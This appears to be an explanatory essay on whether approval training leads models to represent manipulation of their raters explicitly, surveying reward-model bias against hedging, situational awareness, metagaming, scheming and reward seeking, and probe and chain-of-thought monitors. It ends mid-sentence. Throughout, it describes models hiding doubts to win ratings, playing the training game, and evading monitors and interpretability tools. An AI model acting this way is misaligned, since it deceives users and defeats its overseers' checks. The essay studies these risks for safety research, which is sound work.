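# Whether manipulation learned from approval training becomes explicitly represented as models grow situationally aware

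## Training on approval, situational awareness and the detection of intent

Approval training, a standard step in making chat assistants, adjusts an AI model towards outputs that an evaluator rates highly. The evaluator may be a user who presses a thumbs-up button, a paid rater, a program that has learned to predict raters' choices, or an automatic grader such as a test suite. Because training rewards outputs the evaluator rates highly, the model can learn to mislead the evaluator. Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model when it does. The model may represent what the evaluator will believe and choose its words accordingly, or it may have habits that reliably mislead people without any internal representation of misleading them. The difference matters for safety because several methods for catching deception look for an internal representation of deception, which would be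 missing if the model misled people only by habit.

### From ratings to behaviour

The method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and trained the agent on their choices. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some new behaviours.

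In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in three steps. First, contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

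In the last step, the model writes an answer, the reward model gives it a numerical score, and the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score doesn't show why an evaluator would like the answer, and it doesn't depend on how the model produced it. Much of the later disagreement arises because two models that write the same text earn the same reward, even if one writes it from habit and the other from a calculation about the reader.

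Companies also train models on feedback from their users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the company's other reward signals. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The company thinks the clicks probably amplified the problem, in combination with other changes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses as its reward signal the heart emoji that users can attach to a chatbot's reply.

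### An assistant that hides its doubts

Approval measures how good an output seems to the evaluator. Good answers usually seem good, so the training usually does what its designers want. When an answer seems better or worse than it is, the reward still depends on how good it seems.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the standard example, in which researchers trained a robot claw to grasp objects by having people watch a screen and judge whether it had succeeded. The people saw the scene from only one camera, and the claw learned to move between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it was grasping the object. The researchers had to add visual cues that let people judge depth. The robot could have learned this without any notion of a viewer, because training made the claw positions that won favourable judgements more frequent.

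People who rate text have similar blind spots. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that raters who are tired or find an answer hard to assess may fall back on a rule of thumb such as "longer is better", which the reward model then learns and the language model exploits.

A simple example is an assistant that answers factual questions and is trained on raters' approval. For some questions, its best answer has only about a 60% chance of being right, and early in training it often says that it is unsure. Raters give these hedged answers lower scores, and after enough training the assistant gives the same answers without mentioning any doubt. Readers then think the answers are more reliable than they are, and the ratings go up.

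The premise that raters dislike hedges has decent support. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) counted phrases of doubt in several public datasets of rated answers and found them in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference is small, but a reward model trained on these datasets penalised doubt heavily, giving plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically certain ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Because plain statements scored highest, the pressure here is towards leaving out doubt more than towards emphasising certainty. Leaving out doubt is enough to mislead people. In the same work, 25 participants decided whether to rely on an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones, and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when they saw a hedge.

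Newer reward models have the same fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, and their accuracy at identifying right answers fell by 22.6% on average when those answers expressed doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models gave higher rewards when the stated confidence was high, whether or not raters had chosen the answer.

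None of this evidence bears on what the assistant represents when it leaves its doubts out. It establishes that the incentive exists.

### Situational awareness

A model has situational awareness to the extent that it knows it is an AI system that people train, test and monitor, and can use that knowledge. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives a demanding definition, which requires the model to know in technical detail how people develop models like it, to be able to recognise which stage of that process it is in, and to know that these facts are about itself. A model could describe the training of language models at length without ever applying the description to itself, just as a man could know many facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt.

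Other definitions allow for degrees. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) places situational awareness on a spectrum, treats it as testable through behaviour, and distinguishes it from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides it into self-knowledge, recognition of the current context, and the ability to act on both. In one small test, a model must respond in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. It passes only if it recognises that it is an AI and acts on that knowledge.

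Knowing that one is being tested is different from having a model of what the evaluator wants. The two often occur together, and some scales for measuring awareness combine them. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026), for instance, gives a 5 to a model that recognises a test with reasonable confidence, and requires reasoning about the test's purpose for a 7. Even a model that knows a test's purpose may not know which answers are rewarded.

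Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI offer a more useful term for this question in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as posed. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use. For example, it can follow an instruction because a monitor might notice a violation. It can also be wrong about what the evaluator rewards. In one of their examples, a model correctly infers that someone is testing its alignment but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience to every instruction, including dangerous ones.

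For the assistant that hides its doubts, the relevant knowledge is what raters reward. It could use that knowledge in an ordinary conversation outside any test. A model that spots every test, meanwhile, might not know that raters dislike hedges. A rise in measured test awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to think about its evaluators' preferences, and even weaker evidence that it thinks about their beliefs.

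### How intent-based detection works

Intent-based detection of deception looks inside the model for an aim to deceive or a belief that serves that aim.

One place to look for intent is the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, reads this text and flags passages in which the model plans to mislead someone. In the survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe this as using written reasoning as a proxy for the model's beliefs and intentions, and they note that it remains uncertain whether the text reveals genuine intention.

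The other place is the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off these numbers. The easiest kind to build starts from two sets of examples that differ in the property of interest. Averaging the activations over each set gives two points, μ₊ and μ₋, and the probe is the direction from one to the other, scaled to length one:

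p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

For a new activation h, the product p·h measures how far h lies along the direction p. A probe for deceit would take its two sets from episodes in which the model deceives and episodes in which it is honest. Researchers can also intervene by replacing h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component of h along p, and then see whether the output changes. Adding or removing a direction in this way is called steering.

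Now suppose the assistant's concealment is pure habit. The only change from training is that the assistant is less likely to begin an answer with "I'm not sure, but". Its chain of thought, if it writes one, contains some work on the question followed by an unhedged answer. A monitor finds no plan to mislead because there was none. A probe trained on deliberate lies also detects nothing, because the state that accompanies deliberate lying never occurs. Both detectors are correct about what they measure, but the reader still comes away with a false belief.

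A detector may also flag nothing because the model represents the deceit in its activations but doesn't write it in the chain of thought. Unlike a monitor that reads only text, a probe could in principle distinguish this from pure habit.

### Four meanings of "explicitly represented"

People arguing about whether manipulation is "explicitly represented" often switch between claims of very different strength. In the case of the assistant that hides its doubts, the phrase can mean any of the following.

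1. A probe can read information about the evaluator from the activations. It could tell, say, whether the assistant is answering somebody who dislikes hedges.
2. That information affects the output. If researchers delete the direction that the probe found, the hedges return.
3. The behaviour adapts when the model learns new facts about the evaluator. If the assistant reads that this rater rewards candour about doubt, it starts to voice its doubts.
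4. The model represents that its output wins approval by creating a false belief. Some state in the network carries the content that the rater will take the answer to be surer than it is and will approve for that reason, and the model uses this state in choosing what to write.

Claim 1 is easy to establish. A successful probe shows only that a large network's activations contain the information, and much of the information in them has no effect on what the network does next.

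Testing claim 2 requires an intervention, and work on reward models provides an example. Fein and colleagues built a probe from pairs of answers with the same content, one beginning with "I'm not entirely sure" and the other stating the answer outright. Deleting the probe's direction from the reward models' activations sharply reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, so the models carried a readable and causally active representation of hedging. However, this is evidence about the evaluator, not the assistant that learns from it, and the direction represents a feature of the text rather than anyone's beliefs. The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because removing a single direction did not correct it. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a representation.

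Claim 3 shifts the question from the model's internals to its behavior. Here, a reflex is a rewarded habit that stays the same when the facts change, while pursuit means adapting methods to new facts in order to keep gaining reward. An assistant that keeps hiding its doubts after learning that the current rater wants to hear them is showing a reflex.

Pursuit does not prove deceitful intent. An assistant might have learned a general rule of giving each rater the style that rater rewards. It would then drop its hedges for one rater and restore them for another, just as it would shorten its answers for a rater who likes them short. Claim 3 would be true of this assistant, but claim 4 would be false because the assistant would not need a state about what the rater ends up believing. Detectors of intent are designed to detect the state that claim 4 describes, so even good evidence for the other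 three claims does not show that this state exists.

### Intention and manipulation in formal terms

Several researchers have tried to define intention in AI systems. The most developed attempt, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), proposes that an agent intends an outcome if it would lose its reason for acting once the outcome was sure to happen anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it, even if he foresees that he will.

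In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative policy, U the agent's utility, and Y the outcome in question. The agent intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y set to the value it would have had under π]

and if no smaller set of outcomes, and no smaller range of circumstances, would do the same work. Once Y comes for free, the alternative is at least as good, so Y was the reason for preferring π.

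This version depends on the agent's own beliefs and utilities, which are hard to inspect in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome in the world and tests whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and switches policy only when it gains something by switching. The proof does not cover systems that fall short of these conditions, and Ward and colleagues accept that it is unclear how far language models meet them.

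Their best example of the test concerns agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on such levels ran to the end even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, which showed that it had never intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places changed course when the coin moved. Approval training may work similarly. If an assistant's raters all disliked hedges, nothing in its training would separate leaving out doubts from pleasing the rater. It would have a reason to learn the difference if its raters had varied tastes and it could tell them apart.

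The tests on GPT-4 changed the prompt instead. Asked whether to chew aspirin during a heart attack, the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably caused the refusal by naming the explosive, which alerted the model to what it was translating, but a naive reading of the test would imply that the model had intended to teach the user. Telling the assistant that its rater likes to hear about doubts creates the same problem, because the assistant may take the remark as an instruction to hedge and change its behaviour for a reason unrelated to approval.

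*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition of deception that Ward and other co-authors proposed in 2023. One agent deceives a second about a proposition if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second has a false belief about the proposition, and the first does not believe the proposition. Belief is also defined by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently had it observed the proposition to be false.

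Their main illustration is a small war game. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. Its opponent wants to attack only if the signaller is weak, but sees only whether it defends or retreats. A weak signaller would rather retreat, but it values avoiding an attack more, so it defends, and the opponent does not attack. By the definition, the signaller has deceived the opponent. Yet its entire policy is a two-row table, one row for each type, with no representation of anyone's beliefs.

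The oddity comes from a counterfactual. The signaller counts as intending to prevent the attack because it would choose the honest policy if the opponent were bound not to attack. But a fixed table cannot choose anything, so the training process would have had to produce a different table. Similarly, when somebody says that a model "would adapt" to new facts about its evaluator, they could mean that the finished model would adapt on reading those facts, or that further training would change it. Only adaptation by the finished model counts towards claim 3. Approval training as a whole adapts to raters almost by definition, which is not evidence about what the resulting model contains.

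Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If raters mark hedges down because a flat answer persuades them that the matter is certain, their false belief lies on the path to approval. If they simply find hedges tiresome to read, the false belief is a side effect, like Alice's car. The statistics on raters are consistent with both explanations. Under the second, even a perfectly calculating assistant would have no reason to represent the rater's false belief, because that belief does not increase approval. Claim 4 therefore depends on why raters mark hedges down, as well as on facts about the model.

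Manipulation is broader than deception, since a true statement can also manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions. A system has an incentive to influence a person in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. The influence is covert to the degree that the person is unaware of it. The paper discusses harm mainly by comparing how the person fares with how they would otherwise have fared. It names approval training as a likely source of incentives to manipulate, and suggests that language models may sound authoritative when wrong because that tone persuades raters.

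The assistant that hides its doubts counts as manipulative on three of the four dimensions. It has the incentive, readers do not know that it has left anything out, and they are harmed when they rely on a wrong answer they would otherwise have checked. The open question is intent, which Carroll and colleagues introduce to separate manipulation that happens by chance from manipulation that is part of a deliberate, systematic pattern. If the assistant acts from habit, it fits neither category, because its concealment is systematic but not deliberate. Much of the dispute is about whether approval training mostly produces this in-between kind of behaviour.

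One can also define deception without reference to intent. *AI Deception* counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's own and to an action that benefits the sender. Under that definition, a habit can be deceptive if it recurs reliably and benefits the sender. This seems the better definition for measuring damage, but it doesn't help a detector that searches for intent.

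### Two questions in dispute

The first question is whether explicit representation, in the sense of claim 4, will arise as models learn more about their own training. Those who expect it argue that a capable model will benefit from modeling its evaluators, since one good account of what they believe and reward can replace many separate habits. OpenAI's metagaming study offers some support for this, suggesting that reasoning about oversight may be so widely useful that heavy training tends to select for it. Those who doubt it reply that training selects outputs, so misleading habits can build up gradually with no plan behind them. A model might also know a great deal about its evaluators and still hide its doubts by reflex, because the reflex formed early and has always been rewarded.

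The second question is whether detection would work if models did come to represent this manipulation explicitly. Intent-based detectors need such a representation as their target, but they could fail even if it exists. The model might never write down its intent to manipulate, and a probe trained on crude, instructed lies might not respond to a quiet omission. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that a system's planning will not look, in its own internal terms, like planning to influence a human mind. Developers who train a model against detectors, whether these read text or activations, may also teach it to avoid them, as OpenAI warns.

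## The case that capable models will model their evaluators explicitly

Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) that a capable model will come to understand the people who rate it and use that understanding to win better ratings. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research on a computer. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then learns to imitate people, and finally practises a very wide range of tasks for rewards based largely on human judgement. Cotra assumes that Magma takes only obvious safety measures, such as marking Alex down for lies and retraining it whenever researchers catch it misbehaving.

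Programs that play video games, such as AlphaStar, arguably memorise long sequences of moves, because they play far more games than any human could. Language models cope better with unfamiliar situations, and Cotra attributes this to their having to predict many kinds of text accurately. A model that had to predict only the wedding announcements in the *New York Times* could memorise them, and one that had to be only fairly good at many kinds of text could rely on crude statistics. But a model that must be very accurate on many kinds of text has to learn underlying regularities, including how people think.

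The people Alex learns about include its raters, since each rating gives Alex some information about what they look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. Magma also has reasons to teach Alex about Alex's situation. An assistant that knows what it is will be more helpful, and a model meant to automate machine learning research must know how engineers build reward signals. Cotra expects Alex to end up like an English student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect essay grades.

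Alex then uses this knowledge because doing so increases its reward. When Alex knows that raters are wrong about something, it gets less reward for telling the truth than for repeating what they believe. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have got more reward by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and disregards Magma's intentions whenever following them would reduce its reward. The opening summary of *Without specific countermeasures* predicts that Alex will do this "knowingly", so the prediction covers what Alex represents as well as how it behaves.

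Better raters would not remove the incentive. If Magma hired more thoughtful people, Alex would gain by finding the mistakes that thoughtful people make, and if Magma set traps, Alex would gain by estimating whether it was in one. Even if training contained no situation in which Alex could tell that deceit would earn more reward, honesty would only do as well as playing the training game. This part of the argument counts most against the idea that manipulation remains a set of habits, because a trick that worked on the old raters may fail on the new ones, but the ability to work out what a rater will accept would still be useful.

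### Aiming at the reward

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) is mainly about models that behave well in training so as to gain power later. It also describes a simpler kind of model that matters more for manipulation of raters, the "reward-on-the-episode seeker". Such a model understands how its outputs get their scores, cares about some part of that process for its own sake, and acts accordingly. An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes a model to do well, which might be one conversation or one coding task.

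Reinforcement learning does not automatically produce this aim, because it rewards outputs and leaves open which aims, if any, the model acquires. But Carlsmith thinks aims close to reward deserve special attention because they lead to highly rewarded behaviour, particularly in a model that knows its situation, and because developers can more easily train other aims away. For example, if developers put a model driven by curiosity in a situation where curiosity earns no reward, training will weaken the curiosity. It is much harder to construct a training episode in which seeking reward earns a low reward.

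One might object that "win the rater's approval" is a complicated aim for training to build. Carlsmith's estimate of the cost suggests otherwise. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most

(0.01 × 10¹²) / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters,

or one millionth of the network. The model needs these concepts anyway to understand the world, so the extra cost is only that of connecting one of them to its choices, which Carlsmith thinks is probably extremely small. The estimate comes from a comparison of scheming with other aims, but it applies just as well to a concept of what raters approve of, or of what they will believe.

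*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, describes situationally aware reward hacking, in which a model would behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in its feedback only where it predicts that nobody will notice. To make that prediction, the model needs some idea of who is looking and what they can see. If raters penalise the misbehaviour they catch, training then favours the kinds they miss.

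They also suggest that a model is most likely to learn the aims that go along most consistently with reward. If raters often give high scores because of false beliefs, the aim of being "maximally convincing to humans" fits the scores better than the aim of telling the truth. The assistant that hides its doubts might acquire this kind of aim, and would then leave out a hedge because the reader would find the answer more convincing without it.

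### One model in place of many habits

The case for explicit modelling can be put in four steps.

1. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, supplies concepts of raters, tests and marking rubrics.
2. Where evaluators and tasks vary, one general model of evaluators can replace many separate habits.
3. Training that rewards success on new tasks therefore favours the general model over the habits.
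4. A capable model will therefore choose its outputs by using what it knows about its evaluators, including what will mislead them.

Some arithmetic shows why generality might win. Suppose that a model meets 20 kinds of evaluator and 50 kinds of task, and that the best output depends on both. A model that learns a separate habit for every combination needs up to

20 × 50 = 1,000 habits.

A model that learns what each kind of evaluator rewards and what each kind of task requires, and can combine the two, needs about

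20 + 50 = 70 pieces of knowledge.

The difference also affects how fast the model learns. If training supplies 10,000 rated outputs, spread evenly, each habit gets 10, while each piece of knowledge about an evaluator gets 500 and each piece about a task gets 200. When a new kind of evaluator arrives, the first model may need 50 new habits, while the second needs one new piece of knowledge.

The two models differ most on new combinations of task and rater. Suppose an assistant has written code for hurried raters and given medical advice to careful ones, but has never given medical advice to a hurried rater. Separate habits would give it no guidance in that case, whereas combined knowledge would give it at least a guess. Models do generalise across combinations. Ouyang and colleagues trained their version of GPT-3 to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. Ngo,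 Chan and Mindermann take this as a sign that the model had learned one representation of obedience that worked in both languages. This supports the idea that training can produce general representations, though this one concerns instructions rather than the people marking the answers.

Evaluators also change over time. Carlsmith compares a model that aims to satisfy the 2023 reward process with one that aims to satisfy whatever process will actually score it. If training continues in 2024 under revised rules, it will correct the first model wherever the rules differ, while the second adapts. Carlsmith therefore thinks the second aim is more likely, and notes that it gives the model an incentive to predict the reward process and perhaps to manipulate it.

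In the most recent version of the argument, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI suggest that heavy reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable models "might convergently select for metagaming", meaning that different training runs would arrive at the same kind of reasoning. They base this partly on a measured rise in such reasoning during the training of OpenAI's o3 model.

They also describe how this reasoning could survive attempts to correct it. Suppose a model already thinks about what its environment rewards, and developers then train it on cases where it guessed wrong. It could acquire the motive the developers intended, or it could keep reasoning about what earns reward and slightly revise its guess. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the revision may be easier. If they are right, safety training could improve a model's understanding of its evaluators without removing its tendency to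 act on that understanding.

### Whether training varies evaluators enough

The figure of 1,000 habits is an upper limit, and real training may require far fewer. If all 20 kinds of evaluator dislike hedges on all 50 kinds of task, a single habit of omitting hedges earns as much reward as the most detailed model of raters. The pressure to model evaluators therefore comes from the number of different behaviours they reward, and a large pool of raters with the same tastes creates very little of it. With only one kind of evaluator, the model needs either 50 habits or 51 pieces of knowledge, so the general route saves nothing, and it also requires the model to learn how to combine the pieces.

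Ordinary approval training looks closer to that case than to the one the argument requires. In Ouyang and colleagues' method, the language model trains against a single reward model, which averages out most of the differences between contractors. Some variety could remain, because the reward model may favour different styles for different requests, but this training gives the language model little incentive to learn what distinguishes one contractor from another.

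Reinforcement learning on coding and engineering tasks uses more varied graders. One grader may run hidden tests while another applies a written rubric, and a trick that satisfies the rubric can fail the tests. OpenAI's claim about convergence concerns capabilities training, where this variety is plausible, so it is weaker evidence about a chat assistant that learns from thumbs-up clicks.

Carlsmith accepts that habits often outperform explicit reasoning. Pressure to adapt across varied environments favours explicit reasoning about means and ends, but pressure to perform quickly within a limited range favours local rules of thumb. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would work poorly in the cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith thinks a model trained on human feedback to answer short requests could plausibly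 earn much of its reward from similar rules of thumb.

The outcome also depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the room that training leaves for models that get less reward than they could. He compares training with little slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind. If a collection of habits gets nearly as much reward as a general model of evaluators, only training with little slack will replace the habits. Carlsmith tentatively guesses that the reinforcement learning stage has more slack than pretraining. If he is right, this weakens the argument from generality, because models learn the concept of a rater in pretraining but have to learn to use it in the stage with more slack.

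*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several kinds of model that would all do equally well in training: models that aim at reward or something close to it, models that seek reward for the sake of some later goal, and "kludges", which combine many narrower motives that happen to earn reward. A kludge might, for example, hardcode test cases or tell users what they want to hear, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*. High reward alone therefore cannot show that a model has a general picture of its evaluators. The argument from generality has to rely on new situations, where a kludge should fail more often.

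### Whether a model uses the concepts it has

Large language models almost certainly have concepts of raters and tests. In 2022 Cotra noted that GPT-3 could not consistently predict descriptions of its own architecture and training. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann later found that a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions about such matters. They add that language models do not apply what they know in every context, so a high score does not show that a model uses that knowledge when it writes an ordinary answer.

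Knowing how companies train language models is also different from knowing that one is such a model, just as a man could know facts about Brad Pitt without knowing that he is Brad Pitt. Carlsmith notes that when GPT-4 says OpenAI trained it, it may have learned only that this is the right reply. Carlsmith is wary of relying on that explanation for more capable models, and points out that a model might not need many facts about itself. It could decide that it will probably do better by scoring well, whatever it is and whenever it is running.

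In OpenAI's study, o3's written reasoning mentioned alignment tests more often during part of its training, but its ability to tell tests from real interactions, when asked afterwards, did not improve significantly. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that training may have changed how readily the model used this ability without much changing the ability itself. If so, greater situational awareness does not by itself produce explicit modelling of evaluators. A model can leave its knowledge unused until some form of training rewards using it, and a model with only modest knowledge might use all of it.

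A model can also exploit a grader without thinking about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as representing a grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards, and they test this definition by changing those beliefs. They contrast a reward-seeking model with one that has simply learned to add an instruction to skip any difficult test. The second model cheats every time but need not reason about how the grader works. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), says that a situationally aware model *can* learn to model its grader and target its judgements. This claim is weaker than that of Cotra, who thinks the pressure of training makes that outcome likely.

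### Whether the rater's mistake is part of the model

Even if a model learns the 70 pieces of knowledge in the example, they might include nothing about anyone's beliefs. An entry such as "this kind of rater rewards short, confident answers" describes a preference. A model that combined 20 such entries with its knowledge of 50 tasks would be like the assistant that matched each rater's preferred style. It would show pursuit without representing anyone's false belief.

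Beliefs become useful when evaluators differ in what they can find out. Suppose that two raters both dislike hedges, but one has a list of correct answers and the other does not. The assistant has an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Both raters give a hedged answer 0.7 points. The rater without the list gives any unhedged answer 1 point, while the rater with the list gives it 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The expected scores are:

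| | Unhedged answer | Hedged answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater without the list | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Rater with the list | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.7 |

The assistant does best by hiding its doubt only from the rater who cannot check. Two fixed rules would cover this case, but other raters might run code, search the web or read only the summary, and each method of checking catches some errors and misses others. The number of rules then grows just as the number of habits did, and a single model that predicts what each rater will believe can replace them. A state with the content "this may be wrong, and this rater will not find out" is very close to an explicit representation of deceit. The argument from generality can therefore support claim 4, but only where training varies what evaluators know as well as what they like.

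The classic examples differ in how close they come to deliberate deceit. In Cotra's story about the Church, the raters already hold the false belief. Alex must represent that belief to avoid contradicting it, but does not have to plan to make them believe anything new. Cotra's scenario also includes Alex manipulating people into thinking it did a better job than it did, which is much closer to deliberate deceit. Situationally aware reward hacking is closer too, because it depends on predicting what evaluators will miss.

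The aim of being convincing is more ambiguous. A model with that aim would use the same internal state to explain a correct proof and to defend a wrong answer. That state would represent the model's effect on the reader, but not that the reader was coming to believe something false. The model might hold that information elsewhere, in whatever represents its own confidence, without connecting the two.

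### From a represented aim to a detector

Explicit modelling has an apparent advantage for safety because it should be easier to detect. If a model had learned 1,000 separate habits instead, researchers might have to discover each one separately. If it uses a single representation of its evaluators across many tasks, a probe that finds this representation during coding might also work on medical advice. Working out what a rater will accept can also take several steps, and a model that reasons in writing might write some of them down.

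Behaviour could also reveal the aim. Carlsmith proposes "honest tests", in which developers give a model credible evidence that bad behaviour will earn reward in this episode and see whether it misbehaves. Because the offer is real, a model that seeks reward on the episode has every reason to misbehave and so reveal its aim. Developers who confirmed this would know which incentives the model responds to, and Carlsmith thinks that would help them predict and control it. Getting the model to believe the offer is difficult, especially if developers have deceived it in other tests. An honest test also cannot distinguish a model that represents the rater's false belief from one that follows rewarded tastes.

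Researchers who expect explicit modelling mostly present it as a danger and do not promise that it can be detected. *Scheming AIs* assumes that strong tools for reading a model's internal reasoning are unavailable, and lists them among the things researchers should try to build. It suggests pushing models to reason in writing, and perhaps keeping that writing out of the reward process so that it reflects their reasoning more accurately. Cotra expects Alex eventually to pass every behavioural test Magma can devise, and treats reading its thoughts directly as a possible safeguard outside the basic training method. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann suggest that a model might work out which lies existing interpretability tools could expose, and tell only lies that those tools would miss.

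Their definition of an internally represented goal makes detection even less certain. A model has such a goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to favoured outcomes, but the outcomes, predictions and plans can all be implicit in the network's weights and activations. Such a goal could guide the model without taking a form that a simple probe can read. Redwood Research is more cautious about motives. It calls a model a reward-seeker as a way of predicting the model's outputs from its inputs, without claiming that anything resembling a belief or a motive exists inside. Two researchers could therefore agree that a model will seek reward but disagree about whether a detector would find anything.

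Written reasoning may be only a temporary source of evidence. OpenAI warns that models could continue metagaming after they stop putting it into words. Its researchers are therefore using models' current written reasoning to check other detection methods, while they can still read enough of it to do so.

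## The case that training keeps the skill implicit

A system can become very good at manipulating people without any plan to manipulate them. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a future in which this happens across a whole society. He starts from the difference between goals people can measure quickly and goals they can't. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. Helping Bob decide whether to vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano also contrasts making people feel less uncertain, which is easy to measure, with making them know more, which is not. This contrast fits the assistant that hides its doubts.

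Machine learning widens the gap because it can test far more strategies than people can. In the story, companies that pursue profit end up manipulating their customers, advisers convince investors that their money has changed the world, and police forces create a false sense of security. People respond by improving the measures and banning particular abuses, until the systems become so complex that these fixes also depend on trial and error. Manipulation keeps improving throughout, but the process doesn't require any system to represent what it is doing to people.

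The story doesn't rule out such systems. Christiano mentions that one could also get Bob's vote by building a good predictive model of Bob and searching for actions that will sway him. The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that understand the world well enough to seek influence deliberately. So the story supports only the claim that manipulation can become effective while still implicit. Whether it would stay implicit depends on how training changes a model.

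### What an update strengthens

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt x with an output y, receives a reward r, and has its parameters θ changed in proportion to

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that output, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move θ to make the output more likely. The first factor, the reward, depends only on the text.

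The second factor does depend on the network's internals, because it strengthens the computations that contributed to the output. If the assistant left out a hedge because of a chance variation in its opening words, the update makes that variation more common, but if it did so because it predicted what the rater would believe, the update strengthens its use of the prediction. Training therefore amplifies whatever already produces rewarded outputs, and the case for implicit skill rests largely on the assumption that chance variations in wording do so before predictions about the rater.

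Training is likely to find a habit before it finds a deliberate strategy. An untrained assistant sometimes begins with "I'm not sure, but" and sometimes doesn't, so the unhedged version appears within a few training samples. To leave out the hedge deliberately, the assistant must represent the rater, predict what each version would make the rater believe, and choose its wording based on that comparison. A weak model will do some of this badly and score lower than it would with the habit. Christiano gives a similar reason for some optimism about systems that seek influence. Training modifies successful systems gradually, so they may be doing roughly the right thing before they are sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to raise their score. But in a sophisticated system, slightly more influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the intended goal.

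Training does little to replace a habit that already works. Many current methods sample several answers to the same prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Suppose two hedged answers score 0.7 each and two plain ones score 1.0 each. The average is 0.85, so the plain answers get +0.15 and the hedged ones −0.15. Once the model has formed the habit of answering plainly, all four answers score 1.0 and every difference is zero. An answer that came from a careful calculation about the rater would get no extra reinforcement, and it would score below the others if training also penalised long reasoning.

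### Reflex and pursuit

Symbols make the distinction between reflex and pursuit exact. Let e stand for what the model has read about its evaluator in the current conversation. A reflex gives the same output whatever e is. Pursuit gives the output

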